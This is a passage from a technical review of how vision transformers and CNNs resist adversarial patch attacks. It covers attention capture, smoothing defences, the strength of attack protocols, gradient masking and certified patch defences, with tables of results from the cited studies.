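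That supports only a weak version of attention capture. Gu and colleagues also write that the attention weight on the attacked token is close to 1 and the other weights are close to zero. If that held in every layer, most of the gradient should fall on the patch, but almost 98% of it falls elsewhere. Perhaps the patch captures a few attention heads in a few layers, and that is enough to change the label.

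They also used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the output. The maps show DeiT's attention moving towards the patch. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of such maps. Rollout ignores the network's non-linear steps, and in experiments on language models, researchers found that very different attention weights could lead to almost the same prediction. A map showing that attention moved therefore doesn't prove that the move caused the mistake.

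Gu and colleagues explain the transformer's resistance to random damage in the same way. In their rollout maps, DeiT attends less to corrupted squares, while ResNet's feature maps treat them like any others. This resistance seems to depend on how much of the original content survives. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele tested RVT-Ti, a transformer designed for robustness, on an image with 10% of its tokens damaged. Adding heavy noise to those tokens lowered the network's confidence in the right class by only 2.5 points. Replacing them completely with random noise lowered it from 63.8% to 17.3% and shifted the attention maps considerably, although the noise was not optimised.

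### One key that suits every query

A captured token has to attract many different queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how a single key can do so. In many trained transformers the queries form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If q̄ is the average query, moving the attacked key k by t·q̄ changes its inner product with query qⱼ to

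qⱼ·(k + t q̄) = qⱼ·k + t (qⱼ·q̄)

When the queries point in roughly the same direction, qⱼ·q̄ is positive for all of them, so moving a key along q̄ raises its logit for every query. If keys and queries were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

In tests on synthetic tokens, the attack had to make at least 95% of queries give one key at least 99% of their attention. It needed a smaller change when the vectors were longer, the projection matrices were larger, or the token averages were further from zero. Trained transformers meet these conditions. In the first layer of DeiT-B, training raised the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which measures how much they can amplify a change, from 0.8 to 175.

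Ordinary gradient attacks may largely fail to exploit the attention weights. The gradient of an attention layer runs partly through the weights and partly through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller, because a saturated softmax barely responds to small changes. PGD therefore changes mostly the values and leaves the weights almost fixed. This complicates Gu and colleagues' account, because they made their patches with ordinary PGD. Those patches may have fooled DeiT mostly through the content of the attacked token, with the shift in attention as a side effect.

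Lovisotto and colleagues attack the attention weights directly by adding a second term to the classification loss. For each head and layer, this term averages the pre-softmax logits between all queries and the attacked key. They rescale queries and keys to make heads comparable, then combine the results with log Σ exp, which favours the heads that are easiest to capture. Another version uses only the class token's query. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16×16 patch in the top left corner and 250 steps of PGD, with and without momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the class-token version of the attention loss. "384" marks a larger input image.

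| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD + attention loss | PGD with momentum | Momentum + attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-Ti | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

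The attention loss helps the attacker every time, but momentum helps far more on DeiT-B. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, later reduced DeiT-B's 13.1% to zero using only a classification loss. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, the attention loss made little consistent difference. A good search can evidently break these classifiers without attacking their attention.

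The results on DETR are better evidence for capture. DETR is an object detector that runs a ResNet over the photograph and passes each position of its feature map to a transformer as a token. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner of 100 photographs and tried to make DETR miss the objects. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds and outlines objects more accurately, and ignored boxes that lay mostly under the patch.

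They then restored the one attacked token to its value in the clean image and repeated the test. In the table, the number before each arrow is the mAP under attack, and the number after it is the mAP with the token restored. "DC5" marks versions with a finer feature map.

| DETR version | Clean | Classification loss only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 → 39.0 | 21.0 → 51.9 |
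| ResNet-50, DC5 | 54.3 | 17.7 → 17.5 | 7.3 → 52.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 → 33.4 | 2.1 → 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 56.7 | 34.7 → 35.7 | 4.2 → 56.6 |

In DETR, restoring a single token out of at least 625 undoes nearly all the damage from patches made with the attention loss. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map that the token causes the damage, because the test changes the token and measures the effect. The same repair does almost nothing against patches made with the classification loss alone, even when they had more than halved DETR's score. One corrupted token can therefore disable DETR, but these ordinary patches work some other way, perhaps through several tokens at once.

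### Does spreading the attention help?

A natural defence against attention capture is to keep any one token from taking too much weight. Gu and colleagues' Smoothed Attention does this by dividing every logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. In the worked example, T = 2 lowers the attacked logit from 8 to 4. Its exponential falls to 54.6, so its share of the attention drops from 94% to 54.6 / (54.6 + 196), or about 22%.

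Gu and colleagues state that smoothing brings the attacked token update closer to the clean one:

d(smoothed, clean) < d(original, clean)

They assert this inequality without proving it, and it is false in general. If a patch leaves the attention weights unchanged, the deviation by their measure is zero for the original network but not for the smoothed one, because smoothing itself changes the weights. The inequality needs a condition on the clean weights. In the worked example, it holds if they are all equal, and smoothing then makes the deviation about 4.4 times smaller.

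In their experiments, smoothing made DeiT and the hybrid LeViT more robust, with little loss of clean accuracy, but barely changed Swin. They took the improvement as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability, but they describe no attack adapted to the defence. At T = 2, an attacker who can raise the logit to 16 regains the full 94%. Smoothing may still make the attack harder, because normalisation inside a transformer limits the size of the logits, but measuring the effect would require an adapted attack.

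*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) retested the temperature method on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. A 150×150 patch was meant to make the network output labels that the attacker had chosen for the whole scene. Without a defence, the overlap between the output and those labels was 79.2% for a network built on DeiT, and the method reduced it only to 75.1%. For a network built on a plain ViT, the method reduced the overlap from 70.4% to 57.0%, but it also lowered performance on clean images by almost five points.

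Their own defence provably limits each token's attention weight to a chosen maximum, τ. It squeezes every logit into the range from 0 to ln((N−1)τ/(1−τ)), where N is the number of tokens. A token's weight is largest when its own logit is at the top of the range and all others are at 0, and it then equals τ. With τ = 0.3 and half of the attention weights dropped at random, the overlap fell to 51.7% for DeiT and 53.8% for ViT.

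The proof limits the weight of each token separately, though, and a 150×150 patch covers dozens of tokens. With 197 tokens and τ = 0.3, twenty attacked tokens at the top of the range could still together receive 90% of the attention. The limit would effectively constrain only an attacker confined to one token, and only within a single layer.

Spreading attention evenly does not by itself make a model safe either. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, argues that attention over more tokens is harder to attack, and found that groups of brain scans with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable. But in *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used an L∞ attack at 8/255 to push DETR's attention towards a uniform spread, and its mAP fell from 42.1 to below 3. Reversing or shuffling the order of the logits had a similar effect. The attack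 also changes the features that the attention layers receive, so the change in attention may not explain the whole drop.

### How far a patch reaches in a CNN

In a ResNet, a patch can affect only the positions whose receptive fields include it. These fields grow with depth, and in ResNet-50 they become wider than the 224-pixel input during the stage with 14×14 maps. By the last layer, a patch in one corner can in principle affect the entire 7×7 map. But distant pixels usually have much less influence than near ones, so most of the 49 positions that the network averages still carry evidence for the right class. A patch can still mislead the network, because activations have no upper limit and a few extreme ones can outweigh the rest in the average.

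Yuan and colleagues measured this reach by tracing the gradient of the central output back to the input across 1,000 images. The input area that influenced the output was small for a ConvNeXt network, moderate for one with Swin's windowed attention, and almost the whole image for a ViT. Vulnerability rose in the same order, as the networks' outputs overlapped with the attacker's labels by 5.9%, 29.3% and 74.6%. A second set of networks separates the effect of attention from that of the rest of the transformer design.

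| Segmentation network | Reach of attention | Overlap with attacker's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FCN on ResNet-101 | no attention | 7.0 |
| FPN on PoolFormer | no attention | 9.6 |
| UPerNet on Swin | windows | 20.8 |
| Nonlocal on ResNet-50 | whole image | 40.4 |
| UPerNet on DeiT | whole image | 79.2 |

PoolFormer has the layout of a transformer but uses simple pooling in place of attention, and it resists the patch almost as well as the pure CNN. Nonlocal is a CNN with global attention added, and its output overlaps with the attacker's labels nearly six times as much as the pure CNN's does. These networks also differ in size and in other components, so the exact gaps are not a reliable measure of attention's effect. Segmentation also exaggerates the importance of long-range influence, because a patch in one corner has to change labels on the far side of the picture. In classification,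 strong local damage may be enough to change the image's single label.

### Position and alignment

Reach also explains why a patch's position matters more in a CNN. Gu and colleagues attacked each token position in turn and found similar fooling rates across the image for DeiT, but higher rates near the centre for ResNet. To check whether this was because ImageNet objects tend to be in the centre, they repeated the ResNet test on images with the object in a corner. Central patches still worked best. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels feed into more of the network's units than corner pixels do. In DeiT, every token can interact with every other from the first block.

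When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre, ResNet-50's robust accuracy under PGD with momentum fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. ViT-B's fell from 3.1% to 2.4%, and DeiT-B's rose from 16.8% to 20.9%. A test that uses only corner patches therefore overstates the CNN's robustness to an attacker who can choose the position.

Patch attacks on DeiT-Ti, like those on DeiT-S, depend on how the patch lines up with the token grid. Gu and colleagues' patches still fooled DeiT-Ti in 28% to 29% of cases after a horizontal or vertical shift of one whole token, but in fewer than 3% after a shift of one pixel. They fooled ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 in fewer than 1% of cases after every shift, including shifts of 16 and 32 pixels.

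Gu and colleagues say that a patch remains effective after a whole-token shift because it can still mislead the attention. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the embedding matrix E turns the same 768 pixel values into the same vector in any token, so a whole-token shift changes only the position vector. A one-pixel shift divides the pattern differently between tokens, so E produces different vectors. Any network that cuts its input into separate squares could show this effect, with or without attention.

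The ResNet result is more surprising because a 32-pixel shift moves the patch by exactly one cell of the final feature map, so its alignment with every filter stays the same. The patch still stops working, which suggests that a patch against a ResNet depends heavily on the image content around it.

### Networks that do not fit a pure attention story

Swin uses attention, yet Gu and colleagues found it as robust as the CNNs. In its first stage, a 16×16 patch can cover 16 of the 49 tokens in a window, enough to dominate that window but nothing beyond it. In the last stage, a single window spans the whole image, but each token covers 32×32 pixels, so the patch fills only a quarter of one. Attention alone therefore doesn't make a network fragile. DeiT, unlike Swin, applies attention over the whole image in the early layers, while the attacked token still consists entirely of the attacker's pixels.

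MLP-Mixer is evidence against the opposite explanation, that global reach alone makes a network vulnerable. Like DeiT, it mixes image tokens across the whole image, but a patch fooled it only about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Its mixing weights are fixed after training, so an attacker can change what a token contributes but not how much weight it receives. Together, the two networks suggest that the vulnerability comes from combining global reach with weights that depend on the image. This conclusion rests on very few networks, and the Mixer was larger than DeiT-S.

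XCiT's attention weights also depend on the whole image, but they connect feature channels, so no single token has a weight for the attacker to capture. When Croce and Hein attacked standardly trained networks by searching over many patch positions, XCiT-S kept 4.1% robust accuracy, ResNet-50 kept 1.2% and DeiT-S kept 0.0%. These differences amount to a few dozen images in 1,000, and the public models used different training recipes, so the results hardly establish a ranking. They do show that a transformer-like network need not be weaker than a ResNet.

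Croce and Hein also found that patches aligned with the token grid raised the loss of DeiT-S much more than unaligned ones, while alignment made no particular difference for XCiT-S and ResNet-50. After adversarial training, it no longer made a difference for DeiT-S, although the architecture was the same. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from what the network has learned.

### Tokens that draw attention without a patch

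Many large ViTs develop tokens, called attention sinks, that attract a great deal of attention on ordinary images and usually appear in plain background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenCLIP, a ViT trained to match images with text, and traced its sinks to fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer. These neurons belong to the small network that processes each token separately, and the unusual attention appears only after they have acted. Such networks may also matter in attacks. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the effects of adversarial changes spread earlier and more strongly through them than through the attention layers, though the paper did not study patches.

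Jiang and colleagues moved the sinks by editing the neurons' activations to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. When they moved the sinks onto the tokens covering the word, the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the word. These tokens attracted more attention but did less harm, because a token loses its local content when it becomes a sink. An optimised patch must therefore draw attention without losing its harmful value.

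Register tokens are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a model trained with four of them no longer formed sinks in the image. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that registers relocate the sink without removing it. Neither the 2023 paper nor Jiang and colleagues tested registers against optimised patches. The worked example suggests that registers would offer limited protection. A register at logit 8 would reduce the attacked token's share from 94% to 48%, but an attacker could bring it to 98% by raising the attacked logit to 12.

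Creating a sink also does not necessarily change the output. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass image tokens to a language model, where some tokens develop extreme activations and usually become sinks. In nine of the ten models that form such tokens, changing pixels by at most 1/255 was enough to create or remove them. The models' yes/no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. The attack was not designed to change the answers and did not use a patch, so these results do not rule out harmful capture.

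## How much of the measured gap comes from the attack used?

A network can stay accurate under a patch attack because it is robust or because the search for a patch was poor. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robust accuracy as particularly sensitive to how researchers configure the attack. If a search works less well on one design than on another, it can create a gap between two equally fragile networks or hide a real gap. Under stronger attacks, ResNet-50's large lead over DeiT-S against single-token patches shrank to about one point, and DINOv2's apparent robustness to L∞ attacks disappeared.

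### Searching over positions

Croce and Hein built an attack that searches for the best position and colours for a 16×16 patch. The patch can cover exactly one token of a 224×224 image in 14 × 14 = 196 positions. The attack also tries 13 × 13 = 169 positions centred on the crossing points of the token grid, where the patch covers a quarter of each of four neighbouring tokens. It runs APGD for 20 steps at every position, keeps the 20% with the highest loss from each set, and runs 480 more steps at each of those. This comes to about 42,000 steps per image, compared with 250 in Fu and colleagues' attack.

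This search left DeiT-S with 0.0% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 with 1.2%, compared with 6.25% and 24.00% in Fu and colleagues' tests. The difference in test images between the two studies can hardly explain ResNet-50's 23-point drop. The stronger search cut the gap from nearly 18 points to about one, mostly by finding patches that the earlier search had missed on ResNet-50.

The gap in Fu and colleagues' results depends heavily on how they chose the square to attack. With the classification loss alone, ResNet-50 led DeiT-S by 24.2 points when they picked the square at random, and by 12.3 points when they picked the one where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels. Compared with random choice, picking the most sensitive square did more damage to ResNet-50 but less to DeiT-S, which kept 11.70% accuracy instead of 7.41%. Their published gap of 17.8 points uses the most damaging rule for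 each network.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, moved ready-made patches across photographs in steps of two pixels. One 50×50 patch, covering 5% of the image, fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random and on 32% when a rule chose among four preset positions. For 84% of images, at least one position fooled the model. The reported number of runs is under 1% of the combinations they describe, so these figures probably come from a subset. They planned tests on ViT and ConvNeXt for a later release, so their results do not show whether patch position matters as much for transformers.

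Gu and colleagues' fooling rate of 30.6% for ResNet-50 is an average over patch positions, so almost every image could still have at least one position where a patch fools the model. The average matters more for an attacker who cannot control where a sticker appears in the photograph, and the worst case for one who can edit the image file.

### When every network is near zero

Robust accuracy is a poor measure of which network is weaker once an attack fools almost every network on almost every image. In Fu and colleagues' results, ResNet-50's lead over DeiT-S falls from 17.8 points when the attacker gets one square to 6.5 with two, 2.6 with three and 1.0 with four. The lead shrinks because DeiT-S's accuracy is already at or near zero and cannot fall much further, while ResNet-50's still can.

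ResNet-50's 1.2% is 12 of Croce and Hein's 1,000 images. If both networks were tested on the same images, a difference of 12 to none is unlikely to be chance. But a longer search might succeed on some of the 12 images where this one failed.

Three other measures can still show differences at this point, with varying reliability:

- **Fooling speed.** Gu and colleagues needed fewer steps to fool DeiT-S than ResNet-50. They averaged only over successful attacks, so the images on which ResNet-50 held out do not count, and the true difference may be larger. The number of steps also depends on the step size, which may suit one network better.
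- **Loss.** Croce and Hein found that patches aligned with the token grid raised DeiT-S's loss far more than unaligned ones, although both kinds reduced its accuracy to zero. Loss is useful for comparing two attacks on one network. It is a poor way to compare two networks, because doubling all of a network's class scores doubles the gap between them without changing a single label.
- **Patch size.** Lovisotto and colleagues reduced both ViT-Ti and DeiT-Ti to 0.0% with a 16×16 patch. With an 8×8 patch, ViT-Ti kept 34.7% and DeiT-Ti kept 51.2%. Patch size has the same meaning for a CNN, but they did not include one in this test.

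### Same corner, different search

Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-B's robust accuracy from 13.1% to 0% with the patch fixed in the same top left corner that Lovisotto and colleagues used, so position cannot explain the drop. All of DeiT-B's apparent robustness there came from weaknesses in the search.

Croce and Hein's attack differed from the earlier one in both its optimiser, APGD, and its loss, so the result does not show which mattered more. They used the margin loss,

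L = max over j ≠ y of z_j − z_y

where z_j is the network's score for class j and y is the correct class. The loss becomes positive as soon as some wrong class overtakes the right one.

Changing the optimiser can also reverse a ranking. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, the version of DeiT-B that takes 384×384 images was 3.7 points ahead of ResNet-50 under plain PGD and 7.3 points behind once they added momentum. The comparison favours DeiT-B, because the same 16×16 patch covers a smaller share of the larger image. But the patch and the networks were the same in both tests, so the reversal is due only to the change of optimiser.

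Nobody has reported results for Croce and Hein's attack on ResNet-50 in that corner. DeiT-B's 0% can't be compared directly with the older 49.0% for ResNet-50, because the older figure comes from a weaker attack.

### Patches that do not line up with the tokens

Most tests on transformers place the patch exactly over a token. In Gu and colleagues' tests, random placement lowered DeiT-S's fooling rate by about 14 points, which suggests that misalignment offers some protection. That protection disappeared in Croce and Hein's tests, where the attacker could choose among many unaligned positions and DeiT-S had 0.0% accuracy with both aligned and unaligned patches. Unaligned patches did more damage to XCiT-S, leaving 4.9% accuracy against 6.7% for aligned ones. A test that uses only aligned patches can therefore overstate the robustness of some transformer-like networks.

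Each of these patches is still made for one photograph and one chosen position. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) tried to make a single patch that works on any photograph and at any position. (This is not the Shao who led the 2021 comparison under L∞ attacks.) A small convolutional network turns random noise into a patch, which is pasted at a random place in each training image. Gradients from the attacked classifier, whose weights stay fixed, are then used to improve the patch. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen class.

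| Patch size | Share of image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80×80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Alignment is evidently not necessary, but these patches are 9 to 25 times the area of a token. Much of the extra area may be needed for a patch to work on every photograph and produce a specific label. Shao did not test any CNNs, so the success rates cannot show which family is weaker.

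The choice of attack does change the result for Swin, which Gu and colleagues found as robust as the CNNs against patches the size of one ViT token. Shao attributes Swin's weakness to its greater use of low-level features. The token grid is another possible explanation. Swin's first tokens are 4×4 pixels, so a randomly placed patch lines up with them once in 16 times, compared with once in 256 for a ViT with 16×16 tokens, and the patch has to work at far fewer alignments.

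### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack fails when the gradients give no useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the typical case, in which the gradient is almost zero at an image even though an adversarial example exists nearby.

The usual cross-entropy loss makes this more likely. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the class scores is

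∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every other class j

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_j is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. If the correct class's score is 20 higher than a single rival's, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small value is harmless in exact arithmetic, but in practice rounding errors can change the sign. The margin loss avoids this particular problem because its gradient is always −1 for the correct class's score and +1 for the leading rival's.

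DINOv2 gives the clearest example of a ranking that depends on this kind of failure. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained at 8/255, first with 50 steps of PGD and then with a stronger suite of two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under L∞ attacks, on the full ImageNet and on a 100-class subset.

| Test set and ε | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, suite | DINOv2 ViT-L, PGD | DINOv2 ViT-L, suite |
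|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 classes, 2/255 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 42.3 | 0.0 |
| 100 classes, 4/255 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 classes, 8/255 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 37.7 | 0.0 |

In the last row, DINOv2 is 22 points ahead of the ResNet under PGD but almost 14 points behind under the stronger suite. The PGD results alone give reason to doubt DINOv2's scores. When ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255 on ImageNet, ResNet-50 loses about half its accuracy and DINOv2 loses barely two points. Even a network that truly resists small changes should do much worse when the attacker can make changes four times as large.

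Vanishing gradients may be only part of the cause. On ImageNet at 4/255, APGD with the cross-entropy loss alone cut DINOv2's accuracy from 15.3% to 0.8%, so better control of the steps probably fixed most of the problem. On the 100-class subset, the same attack left accuracy at 17.3%, and it fell to zero only after targeted APGD, which uses a different loss, was added. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also reports almost no robustness for DINOv2, with 0.3% classification accuracy under attack for the large version.

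As with DINOv2, the choice of attack affects the measured accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), CLIP's average accuracy fell from 17.38% under ten steps of PGD to 1.74% under AutoAttack, with changes of at most 1/255.

PGD can overestimate the robustness of CNNs as well. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested a 20-layer ResNet that still had 16% accuracy under one iterative attack when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. The correct figure is 0%, since such an attacker can replace the whole image. These examples do not show that transformers mask gradients more than CNNs do. Kaufmann and colleagues' table cannot show this either, because only its ResNet was adversarially trained.

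A stronger attack suite does not always change the result. When Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on seven adversarially trained networks, the two attacks they had previously left out lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared simpler gradient attacks with AutoAttack across several training set-ups. Only two set-ups showed an improvement under the simpler attacks but not under AutoAttack, and those differences were not statistically significant.

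AutoAttack can also fail to find adversarial examples that exist. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an added convolutional front end that resisted PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks. An attack designed to bypass the gradient masking succeeded almost every time. Even accuracy under a standard attack suite is therefore only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy.

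### What this means for snow, warps and compression

Kaufmann and colleagues' eight core non-Lp attacks all use plain PGD, with 80 to 100 steps. For an altered image x′ = A(x, δ), the gradient with respect to the hidden settings is

∇_δ L = (∂A/∂δ)ᵀ ∇_{x′} L

The snow attack can thus adjust the snowflakes only through the pixel gradient ∇_{x′} L, which comes from the same network as in an L∞ attack. If that gradient is close to zero or misleading, the snowflake gradient is too. DINOv2 has the highest score on the benchmark, and part of that score may reflect the failure that the stronger suite exposed under L∞ attacks.

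This is an inference. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest AutoAttack as a comparison for future work, but report no such test for the non-Lp attacks. Snow or a warp moves the image to a different region than small pixel changes do, and the gradients there may be more useful to the attack. Kaufmann and colleagues also tuned the step size for each attack, so PGD may work better in the non-Lp tests than it did under L∞.

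Their checks suggest that the attacks work in general, but do not establish that they work against DINOv2. Gradient search reduced accuracy to 7.2%, compared with 74.1% for 1,000 random tries per image. Accuracy also fell with more steps or stronger distortion, but that result is an average over all models and could hide one whose accuracy barely fell. Repeating the benchmark with five random seeds changed the scores of two ResNets very little. These stable scores do not rule out gradient masking, because a search that fails for a systematic reason would fail with every seed.

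Rerunning the experiments would require few changes. The limits on δ are ordinary L2 or L∞ balls, so APGD with the margin loss could replace plain PGD.

### What a fair attack protocol needs

The set of allowed perturbations has to be the same for both networks. For patches, that means the same sizes and the same choice of positions, including the centre and positions off the token grid. A study should report results both averaged over positions and at the worst position for each image, because an attacker may or may not control the placement.

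The search for adversarial examples should be equally thorough on both designs, which may require different methods. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) suggests that ViTs looked more robust in some earlier work because researchers tested them with attacks designed for CNNs. Testing a transformer with a special attention loss and a CNN with only a basic attack creates the opposite bias. One remedy is to run several losses and position rules on each network, with a similar number of steps, and count an attack on an image as successful if any of them fools the network. The attacks have enough steps and restarts when adding more no longer lowers accuracy.

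*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five checks for gradient masking:

- One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model should not beat white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit should always succeed.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit should make the attack more successful.

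For patches, the last check means that accuracy should not rise when the attacker may use more of the image. Sparse Patch-Fool's results for DeiT-S fail this check. A search without gradients is a useful extra check, but its failure to find a successful attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. The search that Lovisotto and colleagues tried left DeiT-B with 57.3% accuracy when the patch was in the corner, while Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to zero with a patch in the same place.

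The patches must also be small enough to keep both networks' accuracy well above zero. A study could test several patch widths and report the width at which each network loses half its clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues trained their networks with matched recipes but did not search for the worst patch position on each image, while Croce and Hein searched positions but used public models with different recipes. Running Croce and Hein's attack on Gu and colleagues' matched pairs, with patches from 8×8 to 16×16 pixels, would test whether the ResNet still leads under a strong position search.

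## Which is easier to protect against patches with a proof?

ViTs usually have higher certified accuracy than CNNs, although a small free-pixel patch fools an undefended ViT more easily. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence classifies correctly and for which it proves that no patch of a stated size can change the predicted label, whatever the patch's colours and position. This gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound. It is less clear how much of the ViTs' lead comes from the architecture, since training on partly hidden images can matter more.

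### Voting over narrow strips

Most of the early comparisons use derandomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied it to ViTs. The defence makes one copy of the image for each column of pixels and blacks out everything except a 19-pixel-wide vertical strip starting at that column. Strips wrap around the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 copies. A classifier trained on such strips labels each copy, and the most common label is the final prediction.

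A square patch m pixels wide can affect only the strips that overlap it. If the strips are b pixels wide, the number of affected copies is at most

Δ = m + b − 1

For a 32×32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. At worst, the attacker takes 50 votes from the winning class and gives them all to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. The label therefore cannot change if

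n_c > max over c′ ≠ c of n_c′ + 2Δ

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c.

Suppose a patch can affect at most 50 of the 224 copies of a photograph, and 150 copies are labeled "dog", 40 "wolf" and 34 something else. "Dog" leads by 110, so even the worst patch leaves it ahead by 100 to 90. With 140 "dog" labels and 45 "wolf" labels, the lead is only 95 and the proof fails. An attack might fail too, because it would have to turn at least 48 of the 50 copies it can affect from "dog" to "wolf". True robust accuracy can therefore be higher than certified accuracy.

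This proof works for any classifier because the 174 copies that the patch doesn't touch are identical to those of the clean image. In a ViT, a patch may dominate the attention throughout one copy, but that changes only that copy's vote. Certified accuracy therefore depends on how well the network recognises an object from a strip showing 8.5% of the image.

### Dropping the hidden tokens

A ViT can skip most of the computation on each copy, whereas a CNN still has to slide its filters over the black area. A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, so only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens contain any of the picture. Salman and colleagues add the position vectors first and then remove the fully black tokens, which barely affects accuracy. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the computation for the other layers grows in proportion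 to it. With 28 tokens, these fall to 1/49 and 1/7 of their full amounts.

In their tests, the defence took 14.0 seconds to process 1,024 images with ViT-S and 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50, which takes 0.67 seconds undefended. It took 31.5 seconds with ViT-B and 694.5 seconds with Wide ResNet-101-2, a larger CNN. Using only every tenth strip cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered its certified accuracy against 2% patches from 38.3% to 36.9%.

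This speed depends on dropping the tokens. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) timed the same kind of vote at 87 seconds with an unmodified ViT-S and 69 seconds with ResNet-50.

### The same vote on ViTs and CNNs

Salman and colleagues compared three pairs of networks on ImageNet with 19-pixel strips. The table gives accuracy in per cent for patches 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide.

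| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| ViT-T | 5 | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT-S | 22 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |

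Each ViT is smaller than the ResNet it is compared with, so size does not explain the ViTs' lead. The final training was also the same, with 30 epochs on randomly placed strips. But the ResNets started from the standard weights in the TorchVision library and the ViTs from DeiT's weights. DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, which pastes rectangles from one image onto another and may already train a network to handle missing parts. Salman and colleagues did not test a ResNet pretrained with that recipe.

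The strip width also put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. It certified fewer images than ResNet-18, even though it is more accurate without a defence. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 with 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy against 2% patches rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained at most 1.3 points from a different width. With the best width for each network, the gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 shrank from 13 points to 6.

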